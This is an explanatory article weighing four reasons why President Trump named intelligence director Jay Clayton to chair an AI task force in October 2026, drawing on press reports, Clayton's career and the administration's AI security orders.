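# Why Trump chose intelligence director Jay Clayton as AI czar in October 2026

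## How the AI czar post came open and went to Clayton

On October 4, 2026, President Donald Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new White House task force on artificial intelligence (AI). That made Clayton the administration's second "AI czar", after the venture capitalist David Sacks. Trump has not fully explained the choice in public. On September 29, after a reporter mentioned Clayton, Trump praised him in three short sentences. Press reports on the appointment quoted Trump on the task force's purpose but not on why Clayton should run it.

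Clayton was not the obvious candidate, because he is a lawyer and former financial regulator, had led the intelligence agencies for little more than two months, and took over a role that a technology investor had shaped. The evidence for Trump's reasons is indirect. The strongest is his own words, followed by statements from named officials and then by what unnamed sources told reporters, and anything beyond these is inference.

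### The two jobs

"AI czar" is an informal name for the White House official who coordinates the government's AI policy. Presidents have long appointed "czars" for problems that involve several departments, most famously drugs. The title carries no legal powers of its own, such as the power to fine a company or block the release of a model. An AI czar therefore depends on influence with the president and on the cooperation of agencies that do have such powers.

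The AI czar's duties were still undefined on September 29, according to Curi's (2026) Axios article *Trump warms to Jay Clayton as AI czar*. Three days later, Scripps News' *Jay Clayton set to be tapped as administration's new AI czar* (2026) described the job as overseeing the administration's policy on AI regulation. The Wall Street Journal used the title loosely, writing that Clayton "effectively becomes" the czar, in a passage that Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026) reproduced.

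The director of national intelligence (DNI) holds a much firmer position than the AI czar, because Congress created the office by law and the Senate confirms whoever fills it. The DNI is the president's principal intelligence adviser and coordinates the 18 US intelligence agencies. Tulsi Gabbard resigned as DNI in May 2026, Trump nominated Clayton in June, and the Senate confirmed him in July with no Democratic votes. Business Standard's *Donald Trump expected to name Jay Clayton as new US AI czar* (2026) said that naming the nation's top spy as czar would be a shift from Sacks.

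Trump named the new body the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred term for AI in general. Researchers use "superintelligence" more narrowly, for AI that surpasses humans. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority and no budget. It answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Any legal power Clayton brought to AI policy therefore came from his existing job as intelligence director.

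### An empty post and a September quarrel

Sacks left the czar's post in March 2026, when, according to Curi, his status as a special government employee ran out. That temporary status lets people from outside government work for it on a limited number of days a year while they keep their private careers. After leaving, Sacks kept talking to Trump about AI and arguing for light regulation, and for a time Sriram Krishnan, a senior AI adviser, made the same case inside the White House, as Curi reported in another Axios article, *Trump's call for "AI Force" sets off weekend scramble* (2026). The vacancy therefore didn't interrupt the policy, which probably helps explain why Trump could leave the post empty for about half a year.

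A public argument over the pace of AI development ended the drift. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a coordinated slowdown, arguing that new models need more time for proper evaluation. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, who runs the rival company OpenAI, and Elon Musk then backed the idea. Academics and campaigners had asked for a slowdown for years, but the request was harder for a president to dismiss when it also came from some of the men who build AI. Researchers were also warning more loudly, as the news agency AFP noted in Deccan Chronicle's *Trump Confirms National Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton As New AI Czar* (2026), and calls for the government to step in were growing.

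Trump had repeatedly said he favoured a light regulatory touch and had called fears about AI's threat to humanity a hoax, according to *Trump expected to tap DNI Jay Clayton for AI czar* (Lotz and Curi, 2026). On Saturday, September 19, about six weeks before the midterm elections, he announced that he was forming an "AI Force" and would soon name a new czar. He said he would not allow a slowdown, and he rejected both the tech leaders' warnings and the public's hostility to data centres, as CBS News reported in *Trump vows to form "AI Force"* (2026).

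Trump gave few details about the AI Force, which he modeled on the Space Force, the military branch he launched in his first term. He said the AI Force would "cherish" the technology and the government would deal with harms through the existing criminal justice system. He accused "Radical Left Democrats" of attacking AI and invited "High I.Q." people to apply for the czar's job. Unnamed sources told Curi that the announcement had surprised Trump's own advisers.

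The czar's post therefore came back as part of a rebuttal. Trump regards the danger as a hoax, so he had no obvious need for a safety official, but he did need someone to answer the people who disagreed with him. Curi's sources expected a seasoned surrogate with Silicon Valley ties who could lead an effort to rebrand AI. Clayton doesn't fit that description well, since he had spent his career on Wall Street and in the courts, and he was not among the five people Curi listed as ones to watch. Either the sources misjudged what Trump wanted or the job changed over the next two weeks.

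There is some evidence that the plan changed. On September 19 Trump talked about something like a new branch of government, and ten days later Curi still described the AI Force as a planned agency. But on October 4 Trump announced a task force of officials who already had other jobs. Its charter tells the group to "develop plans for responding to SI-enabled threats to our society" ("SI" is short for super intelligence) and also to prevent overregulation, according to Riley. That remit covers more than promoting AI.

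Another of Curi's forecasts held up better. Curi suggested that Trump might turn to people already inside the administration, because candidates from the industry would face financial conflicts. The law bars special government employees from taking part "personally and substantially" in government matters in which they have a financial interest. Anyone from the industry would probably have to sell holdings, as Sacks had done with some of his. It was a bad time to sell because Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to offer shares to the public. The potential financial loss to technologists may partly explain why Trump didn't choose one.

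Little happened in public for more than a week after the announcement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent emerged as a front-runner, but Trump ruled him out, saying Bessent did not want the job. On September 29, *Trump plans for AI czar languish ahead of CEO meeting* (Gold, 2026) reported in Semafor that there had been no concrete progress on either the AI Force or the czar's post. Gold doubted that either was then a White House priority.

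### From a stalled plan to an appointment

Trump had lunch that Tuesday with the heads of AI companies and House Speaker Mike Johnson. Clayton was also there. They discussed how to balance innovation with safety, and several of the executives signed a voluntary accord. The same day, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". He also told reporters outside the White House that he wanted to pick a czar within three or four days, and when Axios asked him about the job, he agreed that Clayton would be a good choice.

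No one has publicly explained how a stalled plan got a deadline in one day. The lunch is the most likely cause, since it put the subject, the executives and Clayton in front of Trump at the same time. But Gold could report only what outsiders could see, and the White House may have been closer to a decision than it appeared.

On September 30 Clayton appeared on the business channel CNBC and rejected the idea of a slowdown. "I don't think any American should think that that's a good strategy," he said, as Riley quotes him. Lotz and Curi quote him as applying the point to "anybody in that room", meaning the executives at the lunch. In both versions, Clayton sided with the president in the month's main AI dispute, one day after the president had praised him. There is no sign of whether Trump watched the interview or cared about it.

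Clayton's name leaked on October 1, when CBS News published *Trump likely to pick Jay Clayton for AI czar, sources say* (2026), citing unnamed people briefed on the matter, who also said the administration was discussing whether he would stay on as DNI. The next day, sources told Lotz and Curi that he would add the czar's title to his current one and that an announcement could come within hours. A White House official responded that the president would announce any appointment himself and that "any reporting until then is baseless speculation."

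The unnamed sources correctly speculated that Clayton would become AI czar while remaining intelligence director, but that doesn't mean they knew why Trump chose him.

On Saturday, October 3, Clayton described the task force to the Wall Street Journal. He said it would have 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, which puts the deadline around the beginning of February 2027. Trump made his own announcement on his social network, Truth Social, on Sunday morning, a day later than he had promised outside the White House.

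### What Trump said about Clayton

Trump has said little on the record about Clayton and the czar's job. Before September 29 he had named one qualification, a high I.Q., and ruled out one candidate. Neither remark made Clayton seem a more or less likely choice.

Trump's answer to Axios, the evidence people cite most readily, does not show whether he had already chosen Clayton. When the reporter asked whom he wanted as czar, Trump said, "I have somebody in mind," but named nobody. He would have said the same if he had settled on Clayton, on someone else, or on no one and did not want to admit it. Clayton's name came up only after the reporter prompted Trump, who then said that Clayton was "a good man. He's right here. That's a good idea."

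Trump seems to have been comfortable with the idea of Clayton on September 29. "That's a good idea" sounds like a reply to somebody else's suggestion and would be an odd thing to say about a decision he had already made, though he may have been holding back an announcement. "He's right here" suggests that Clayton was standing nearby, and few politicians would say anything unkind about a colleague within earshot. Still, somebody was probably discussing Clayton before the question came, because reporters don't usually pick a name at random, and two days later CBS News had sources who called him the likely pick. "A good man" is praise of Clayton's character, and doesn't show what Trump thought he knew about AI or wanted him to do about it.

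In the later Axios story, Lotz and Curi wrote that Trump had been warming to Clayton, and added that Clayton, as DNI, had shown that he took the security threats from AI seriously. That description of Clayton is their own. They do not quote Trump giving it as a reason, and it is hard to reconcile with Trump's talk of a hoax.

Trump had said more about Clayton in the summer, when he nominated him as DNI, and in warmer and more specific terms than he used in the autumn. The nomination came on June 11, judging by the date of NTD's *Trump Says He's Nominating US Attorney Jay Clayton* (2026). The Post Millennial's *Trump nominates former SEC Chair Jay Clayton for Director of National Intelligence* quotes Trump calling him "very Highly Respected" and writing that few people in the legal profession "are respected at the level of Jay". This praise came with a different job and concerned Clayton's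 standing among lawyers, but it shows that Trump already thought well of him before the quarrel over AI.

ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) quotes the central sentence of Trump's announcement, which gave the task force the job of coordinating what federal agencies do so that America "continues to lead the World" in AI. Trump also compared AI with the Industrial Revolution and the internet, and promised to protect the interests of all Americans. The Associated Press account in Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), adds that the task force should consult groups ranging from consumers and religious organisations to AI companies, and lists other officials who would serve on it. None of the passages these outlets quoted gives a reason for choosing Clayton, and the two aims of leading the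 world and protecting Americans would have suited almost any candidate.

Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the president asked that a group be put together" to keep the United States ahead in superintelligence and to put the interests of the American people first. This carries some weight as a named official's account of what Trump wanted, but it only explains why the task force exists, not why Clayton leads it.

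Trump may not have deliberated very much over the choice. He had promised a czar and given himself a few days to name one, and his plan had publicly stalled. Clayton was a Senate-confirmed official whom Trump liked and who already served in the administration, and a reporter had just raised his name with Trump. Any claim that Trump was following a long-considered strategy needs more evidence than Clayton's suitability for it.

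### Four explanations

Four explanations fit at least part of this record, and more than one of them could be true:

- Trump gave the job to an official he already trusted to take on difficult problems and solve them.
- Trump, despite his talk of a hoax, had come to treat AI as a matter of national security, and so he turned to his intelligence chief.
- People in the administration disagreed about how firmly to oversee AI companies, and Clayton was somebody whom the rival camps could all accept.
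- Trump wanted some control over the industry without new legislation, and Clayton, as a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets, knew how to get it from existing laws and from companies that police themselves.

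## The case that Trump picked an official he trusts to solve problems

The simplest explanation is that Trump gave a difficult job to a man he had relied on before. Before choosing Clayton for the task force, he had picked him for high federal office four times in less than ten years: as chairman of the SEC in 2017, as the top federal prosecutor in Manhattan in 2020 and again in 2024, and as DNI in June 2026. This is unusual, because many senior officials from Trump's first term never returned for the second.

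Parts of Clayton's career fit this explanation well, because Trump or somebody close to him had a problem and wanted a dependable person to deal with it. But Clayton asked for some of the jobs himself, and the problems didn't always go away after he arrived.

### From corporate law to the SEC

Clayton, who turned 60 in July 2026, studied engineering at the University of Pennsylvania and economics at Cambridge, then returned to Pennsylvania for a law degree, finishing in 1993. He clerked for a federal judge for two years and later joined Sullivan & Cromwell, a New York law firm that advises large banks. He stayed for more than twenty years, working mainly on mergers and share offerings. During the 2008 financial crisis he worked on two emergency deals, JPMorgan Chase's purchase of the investment bank Bear Stearns and Barclays' purchase of much of Lehman Brothers. He also co-headed the firm's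 corporate practice and cybersecurity group, according to his official biography in *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026), published by the DNI's own staff, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

According to Reuters, Joseph Shenker of Sullivan & Cromwell recommended Clayton to Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, and Trump met Clayton in December 2016 to talk about regulation. Clayton was a political independent who had given money to Barack Obama, Mitt Romney and Jeb Bush, one of Trump's rivals for the Republican nomination. The Senate confirmed him as SEC chairman in May 2017 by 61 votes to 37, with some Democrats in favour.

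Any trust Trump has in Clayton therefore probably came from working with him, since neither friendship nor party had brought them together. Clayton ran the SEC until December 2020. That was the last job Trump gave him that matched his professional background.

### Two attempts to send him to Manhattan

The Southern District of New York (SDNY), the federal prosecutor's office in Manhattan, handles many of the country's most prominent fraud and corruption cases. In June 2020, while Clayton still chaired the SEC, he told Attorney General William Barr that he would like to run the office, the New York Times reported. Geoffrey Berman held the job at the time. On June 19 Barr said publicly that Berman had stepped down and that Trump had chosen Clayton to replace him. Berman denied that he had resigned.

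The plan soon failed. Lindsey Graham, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, indicated he would let New York's two Democratic senators block the nomination. Berman did leave, but his deputy took over the office, and Clayton stayed at the SEC for the rest of the year.

Barr later told NPR that Berman had been "living on borrowed time" because Trump had not appointed him, and that Clayton's interest was a chance to put in "a very strong person". Barr's account fits the trust explanation fairly well, but the idea seems to have started with Clayton and Barr, not with Trump. It is also hard to see what problem at SDNY needed Clayton in particular, since he had never worked as a prosecutor. Barr's complaint about Berman also suggests a less flattering motive, that the administration wanted its own man in a powerful office.

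Clayton's reputation for fixing problems other people caused comes partly from outside Trump's circle. He spent the Biden years back at Sullivan & Cromwell and on company boards. In 2021 the investment firm Apollo Global Management made him its lead independent director while it was trying to recover from its chief executive's ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and he later chaired the board.

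After Trump won the 2024 election, Clayton auditioned for attorney general, according to unnamed people cited by Benny-Morrison and Natarajan (2026) in *Trump Turns to Wall Street Power Lawyer Clayton to Calm Pulte Uproar*, a Bloomberg article. He was also interested in running the CIA or the Treasury. Trump chose other people for all three posts and announced on November 14 that Clayton would go to SDNY. This is awkward for the trust explanation, because if Trump had already regarded Clayton as his best problem-solver, he would probably have given him one of those three jobs, which are among the hardest in the government.

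Trump did go to some trouble to get Clayton into SDNY, however. In April 2025 Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, refused to return his "blue slip", the form on which senators consent to nominees for their own state. Within hours Trump appointed Clayton on an interim basis, which needed no Senate vote. The district's judges voted in August to keep him.

At SDNY, Clayton had to keep the peace between a proud office and an administration that had quarrelled with it. Officials in Washington had ordered the office to drop its corruption case against Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, and three prosecutors who had worked on the case resigned as Clayton arrived. He talked to his staff about using his Washington contacts to help the office, and he invited new prosecutors and their families for bagels. In July 2025 the administration abruptly fired Maurene Comey, one of his prosecutors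 and the daughter of James Comey, the former FBI director and an adversary of Trump. Clayton's failure to intervene rattled some of the staff, according to Benny-Morrison and Natarajan, who leave open whether he was unable or unwilling. He kept his good standing with the president.

His office also brought cases that the administration valued, including the indictment of former Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro on drug-trafficking charges. Clayton signed and oversaw that indictment, according to the PBS report *What to know about Jay Clayton* (Ramirez Uribe, 2026). Maduro has pleaded not guilty.

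The most delicate task came in November 2025, when Trump ordered an investigation of Epstein's connections to prominent Democrats. Pam Bondi, the attorney general, gave it to Clayton and called him "one of the most capable and trusted prosecutors in the country". It is the best example from Clayton's record before 2026 of his being trusted with a hard assignment. A more independent prosecutor might also have resisted it, because the president had picked the targets by party.

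### The intelligence post as a rehearsal for October

Clayton's nomination as DNI is the closest precedent for his AI appointment, because both followed a public row. Gabbard resigned on May 22, 2026, citing her husband's cancer diagnosis. Trump chose Federal Housing Finance Agency head Bill Pulte as acting director. Pulte had used his housing post to start investigations of people Trump saw as adversaries, and he had no background in intelligence. Members of both parties objected. They pointed out, as Ramirez Uribe reports, that the law requires a DNI to have "extensive national security expertise".

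Members of Congress refused to renew Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, an important legal basis for collecting foreign intelligence, unless Trump withdrew Pulte. The section was due to expire on June 12, and Trump nominated Clayton on June 11. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, had recommended Clayton, according to the New York Times.

Bloomberg wrote the next day that Clayton was becoming one of the few people Trump turned to "when he's in a pickle". It quoted Rich Farley, a corporate lawyer, who compared Clayton to the quiet fixer George Clooney plays in the film *Michael Clayton*. The situation in September looked similar, since the AI Force had stalled in public when Trump handed it to Clayton, who had helped him out in June.

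But it is not clear that Clayton helped much. The House rejected even a short extension of Section 702 on the day of his nomination. Trump told a reporter that Pulte would still run the office "while we get a very talented person, Jay Clayton". In June, Trump called off Clayton's first confirmation hearing hours before it was due to start, saying he wanted the Senate to confirm Clayton's successor at SDNY first. The Record's *Senate confirms Clayton as intel chief after delays* (2026) describes the delay as part of a turbulent process. Pulte ran the intelligence office for more than a month, and when Clayton replaced him, Congress was still under pressure to renew Section 702, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology.

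Much of this was Trump's doing, so it would be unfair to count it against Clayton's skill. But it weakens the idea that Trump calls in a trusted fixer and lets him do the job. In June, Trump was apparently content to use Clayton's name to calm the Senate while Pulte did the work Trump wanted, including cutting the office's staff.

The hearing finally took place on July 15. The Senate Intelligence Committee approved Clayton nine votes to eight on July 21, the full Senate confirmed him 51 to 47 on July 28, and he took the oath on August 3. Before the vote, Tom Cotton, the committee's Republican chairman, told the Senate that Clayton had promised to help return ODNI to its original size, according to the Congressional Record's *Nomination of Walter Clayton* (2026). Clayton had thus agreed to continue a project that mattered to the president.

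### How much Trump trusted him

Several people who know both men have said on the record that Trump trusts Clayton. Steven Mnuchin, Treasury secretary in Trump's first term, told Bloomberg in June that it would help Clayton as DNI "that the president has confidence in him". Graham said Clayton had Trump's complete confidence. When Clayton took the oath, he thanked Trump for "continued trust and confidence". The two men play golf together, and Clayton sits on Trump's council on college sports. He also often appears on television, which Trump values.

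Trump's own praise also suggests that he trusted Clayton. When the Senate confirmed Clayton, Trump called him "outstanding in every way", and three days later he said at an event that Clayton's whole life had been about doing a fantastic job. Presidents usually say such things about people they have just appointed. Graham was also trying to get a nominee through the Senate, and Mnuchin had left government more than five years earlier. But nobody who knew the relationship seems to have contradicted them, and there is little reason to doubt that Trump liked and trusted Clayton by the summer of 2026.

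Trust also fits the little that Trump said in September better than the other explanations do. His description of Clayton as "a good man" is weak evidence, but he did not mention spies, China or the SEC, and no comparable statement from him about Clayton and the czar's job supports the other explanations.

Leaks also suggest that the White House chose Clayton first and worked out his titles afterwards. When CBS News learned that he was the likely choice, its sources said the administration was still discussing whether he would remain DNI. If Trump had wanted Clayton because he was DNI, there should have been no question of his leaving that job. However, the sources may only have meant that officials were still checking whether one person could do both jobs.

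### The Semafor profile

The word "problem-solver" comes from Gold (2026), *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, a Semafor profile published on October 19, two weeks after the appointment. Gold reported that Clayton had earned "mostly positive marks so far in Washington" as chair of the task force. Gold cited several people familiar with Clayton's work and described the group as focusing on current law to get AI companies to behave responsibly.

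Semafor's description of the article quotes an unnamed person who calls Clayton hyper-competent and "a problem-solver with good instincts", and who adds, "that's why he's so valued." The speaker could be a White House official, a Senate aide or a lobbyist. The last remark seems to mean that Trump values Clayton, but the speaker may have meant Washington in general.

The profile is weak evidence of Trump's motive. Trump chose Clayton on October 4, so how well Clayton ran the task force afterwards could not have been a reason. People also tend to find good reasons for an appointment once it has happened, especially if they now have to work with the appointee.

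It is better evidence of Clayton's reputation, because people had described him similarly before anyone connected him with AI. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said in June that Clayton was known as "an incredibly competent manager", according to the Washington Examiner's *What to know about Jay Clayton, Trump's new pick for intelligence chief*. Gary Cohn, Trump's former economic adviser, told Bloomberg that Clayton could separate policy from political theatre. Trump had presumably heard such things long before October.

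### A lawyer with little experience of AI

Clayton had done very little work on AI before October 2026. ODNI's biography of him, published two months earlier, does not mention the subject. He earned his engineering degree in 1988, when AI was a very different field. His closest legal work was probably on cybersecurity, at Sullivan & Cromwell and at the SEC, which disclosed in 2017 that hackers had broken into its database of company filings. After leaving the SEC, he advised Fireblocks, a cryptocurrency company, and a hedge fund that invested in digital assets. As DNI, he had spent two months in charge of agencies that worry about AI, and he had talked about its dangers at his confirmation hearing and on television.

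AI was the third field in a row in which Trump gave Clayton a senior job even though he lacked the usual background. Clayton had never been a prosecutor when Trump sent him to SDNY. Trump then made him DNI although, as Gregory Treverton, a former chair of the National Intelligence Council, told PBS, running SDNY gives a person some exposure to national security "but not that much". Expertise is a poor explanation for these appointments, and Trump probably made them more because he trusted Clayton than because of his résumé.

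Of course, a president in a hurry might also ignore the résumé, and Trump had set himself a deadline of a few days.

### Other people Trump trusted

This explanation's main weakness is that Trump trusts other people too. Curi reported in September that officials and executives inside and outside the administration were competing for the czar's post. Trust could explain why Trump chose Clayton over the outsiders, but it explains much less about why he passed over the other insiders.

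*Bessent eyed for Trump's 'AI czar'* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) reported on September 22 that Treasury Secretary Bessent had long played a central role in the administration's AI policy. He therefore had Trump's confidence and knew the subject. By Trump's account, only Bessent's reluctance took him out of the running. If Trump was simply choosing among officials he trusted, Clayton was not his first choice.

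The case of Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, is more revealing because he received similar praise in June 2026 and it did not lead to the czar's job. That month he imposed export controls on Anthropic and then held meetings on the sidelines of the G7 summit about access to advanced models, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). He stood beside Trump at the summit press conference, though sources had described him as out of favour not long before. Axios quoted someone as saying of Lutnick, "He's fixing a problem", which is almost exactly how the person quoted by Semafor praised Clayton four months later. People in Washington evidently describe whoever is doing well at the time as a problem-solver.

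Fortune reported that Trump also put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, on the task force. Trump evidently trusted Michael enough to make him a member but wanted someone else to chair it.

Trump's preference for people he trusts explains why he was willing to consider a lawyer with no AI background, and it would have ruled out many candidates from the industry. But he trusts other insiders too, so something else must have put Clayton ahead of them, even if it was only that he wanted the job or happened to be at the lunch. Bloomberg reported that Clayton had privately been open to a more prominent position in Washington while he was still at SDNY. Whether he asked for the AI post is unknown.

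### Whether trust means loyalty

Clayton's critics think Trump trusts him to go along with what he wants. The American Prospect (2026), a liberal magazine, argued in June that Clayton seemed qualified only compared with Pulte and called him "not quite as clumsily loyal". It also objected to his years as a Wall Street lawyer.

The magazine's example was a CNBC interview on June 8, after Trump had suggested without evidence that there was fraud in California's elections. Clayton said the country was doing "an absolutely terrible job" on election integrity and that California's rules on postal voting increased the opportunity for fraud. Ramirez Uribe notes that there is no evidence of voter fraud in the state's primaries, and as a prosecutor in Manhattan, Clayton had no jurisdiction over them. Trump nominated Clayton as DNI three days after the interview.

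The same thing seemed to happen in the autumn, when Clayton rejected a slowdown of AI on CNBC and became czar four days later. The timing is weak evidence of a method, because Clayton had a regular spot on the channel and was likely to give an interview shortly before any promotion, and because in September Trump's praise came first.

The July hearing gives the critics a better argument. Democrats pressed Clayton to acknowledge that Joe Biden won the 2020 presidential election, and he repeatedly refused to say so directly, The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported. He did not endorse Trump's false claim that he won, but he avoided a question that was easy to answer. Many Democrats had welcomed the nomination and signalled that they would support it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Senate confirms Jay Clayton as new intelligence czar* (2026), and their attitude changed after the hearing.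 Clayton gave up a chance of votes from both parties and avoided contradicting the president, which is roughly how a loyal official would behave.

Democrats also objected to something Clayton did at SDNY. He subpoenaed New York Times journalists to testify before a grand jury after the paper reported security concerns about the aircraft that Qatar gave Trump, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US*, an article for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle. Leak investigations are common under presidents of both parties, but this one concerned a story that embarrassed Trump personally.

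Lotz and Curi point out that both parties had praised Clayton's qualifications. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, supported him for the SEC in 2017 and called him "a capable public servant" in June 2026. Warner then voted against him in committee, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Results of Committee Executive Business Meeting* (2026). The party-line vote therefore reflects the hearing more than Democrats' view of Clayton's competence.

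Clayton won 61 votes in 2017, when nobody was comparing him with Pulte. The American Prospect would say that anyone looked good after Pulte, which may explain some of the warmth toward Clayton in June but not the 2017 vote. He has also shown some independence. As SEC chairman, he resisted Trump's call for companies to report results every six months instead of every quarter. At SDNY, according to Benny-Morrison and Natarajan, he avoided the controversies that damaged other US attorneys who had overseen indictments of Trump's perceived adversaries.

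Clayton has a good deal of both competence and loyalty, so it is hard to tell which mattered more to Trump, but comparing June with October offers a small clue. In June Trump needed the Senate's consent for an intelligence director, and senators of both parties had found his first choice, the loyalist Pulte, unqualified. The AI czar's job requires no Senate vote, so in October Trump could have picked someone like Pulte if loyalty was all he wanted. He chose Clayton again, although the trouble Pulte caused over the summer may also have discouraged him from making a similar pick.

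## The case that Trump sees AI as a national security matter

Clayton's job as intelligence director might explain why Trump preferred him to the other insiders he trusted. If the administration saw AI mainly as a contest with China and a new weapon for hackers and spies, the president's intelligence adviser was a natural choice to lead on it.

When Trump talked of a hoax, he was dismissing the fear that AI threatens humanity, according to Lotz and Curi. He could think that fear absurd and still worry that China will steal American AI models or that criminals will use them to break into banks. Officials around him had drawn roughly this distinction since the spring, when the administration changed its policy because of one new model.

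### How Mythos changed the policy

Anthropic's Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws in software. Before its release, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent questioned the heads of AI and technology companies about the security of their models. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos, Bessent called together the chief executives of the largest banks. He described the model's abilities as a "step function change", meaning a sudden jump. Wiles, the White House chief of staff, joined Bessent in meetings with Anthropic. Horizon, an organisation that places technical specialists in federal offices, reports these details in its guide *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*

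Trump's advisers took office opposed to the Biden administration's efforts to test AI models for safety. By early May they were considering something similar, Goldman (2026) reported in the Fortune article *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, told Fox Business that companies might have to prove future models safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, called the change "a 180".

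Goldman also reported that officials justified the new testing mainly by citing immediate national security risks, and less by citing the existential risks that had concerned Biden's team. This is some of the best evidence for the security explanation, because it dates from months before anyone connected Clayton with the czar's job. It shows how officials serving a president who scoffed at AI doom could still want to examine AI models. But it concerns the administration as a whole, and Trump may have cared less about the subject than Bessent or Hassett did.

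Chinese theft of AI technology was the other worry. On April 23 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, released a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mostly in China, of industrial-scale campaigns to extract American AI models. He added that the copies could not match the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). On July 21, the day the Senate Intelligence Committee approved Clayton's nomination, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that the intelligence agencies had not kept pace with Chinese efforts to steal technology and should devote more resources to protecting AI companies, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026).

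People were already asking the intelligence agencies to do more about AI when Clayton took them over. But the administration used the phrase "national security" loosely. It had labelled Anthropic a national security threat after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, a designation Anthropic challenged in court. Since the administration applied the phrase to both Chinese spies and a dispute with an American supplier, we can't infer much from it about which danger Trump had in mind.

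### The June order and the security memorandum

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). In it, he begins by praising American innovation and rejecting burdensome regulation, then turns to the "new national security considerations" that advanced AI brings.

The order mainly sets up a system for identifying models that could be dangerous in the hands of hackers. Three agencies first develop classified tests of what a model can do in a cyberattack: the Treasury, the civilian cybersecurity agency, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks. The director of the NSA then consults other officials and decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can voluntarily give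 the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer choose some of those partners together, so that operators of important infrastructure can use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do.

The House Republican Policy Committee's summary, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes this access as an "early look". The order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence for new models, so Hassett's comparison with drug approval no longer applies. The Commerce Department runs its own voluntary model review.

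The order also covers more ordinary cyber defence. The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators can share information about software flaws and fix them. The attorney general must prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

The order never mentions the director of national intelligence, which is a problem for any explanation that rests on Clayton's title. It gives the decision about covered models to the director of the NSA, who in June was General Joshua Rudd. The NSA is one of the 18 agencies that the DNI coordinates, but it belongs to the Pentagon. If Trump had simply wanted the intelligence official with the most say over advanced models, Rudd would have fit that description better than Clayton.

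The DNI does better in the second document, which Trump issued three days later. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is mainly about getting AI into the hands of soldiers and spies faster, and it gives the DNI a long list of work:

- The DNI must make foreign AI a priority for the agencies' collection and analysis. This covers technology, uses and government policies that threaten American security or competitiveness.
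- With the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the NSA, the DNI must form partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced American models. The partners may share intelligence about threats, stage mock attacks, vet employees and strengthen the security of data centres. One danger is malicious distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a better one.
- The DNI must help the agencies buy the newest models quickly and from several suppliers. For intelligence systems, the DNI must also direct the ending of contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One of these is that no supplier should be able to switch off an AI system that the government depends on.
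- The DNI must work with other officials on testing methods, a strategy for managing AI risks, a training curriculum and exchanges of data and models.

Monitoring foreign AI fits the explanation best, because it is the only task the DNI clearly leads. The DNI shares most of the others with the Pentagon, the NSA or both. Trump addressed the memorandum to fifteen officials, so he hardly singled out the DNI as the government's chief authority on AI.

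Trump does not appear to have had Clayton in mind for these tasks, since he nominated him six days after issuing the memorandum. Clayton inherited them in August. Several were due within 120 days, by October 3, the day before Trump announced the task force. The timing is probably a coincidence, but the deadlines meant that AI was a regular part of Clayton's work during his two months as DNI. His lack of earlier experience with it may therefore have mattered less by October than his biography suggests.

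### What Clayton said about AI

Clayton's prepared opening statement for his July 15 confirmation hearing, *Statement of Jay Clayton* (2026), describes his work on terrorism, counterespionage and Chinese influence in American markets but does not mention AI.

Later in the hearing, Clayton compared the intelligence agencies' outlook on AI with Bessent's, saying "it resonates that AI is not only an opportunity but a threat", according to Curi (2026), in *Trump floats Jay Clayton as AI czar*. When something is both, he added, "you better get your arms around it." This is sensible but general enough to apply to gene editing or cryptocurrency. The reference to Bessent is more informative, because it put Clayton on the same side as the man who had led much of the response to Mythos and who, two months later in September, would be Trump's front-runner for the czar's job.

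Clayton was a little more specific in writing. Democratic senator Michael Bennet noted that Clayton had testified about keeping adversaries from benefiting from American AI, and asked him to support a bill on sharing intelligence about how they use it. Clayton promised to work with the committee to keep adversaries from using advanced models to undermine American security, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Post-Hearing Questions for the Record for Walter Clayton* (2026).

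On September 30, the day after the White House lunch, Clayton told CNBC that super intelligence was "a national security issue". Lotz and Curi report that he said the AI executives at the lunch recognised this too. According to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), he opposed a pause because other countries were continuing to develop the technology.

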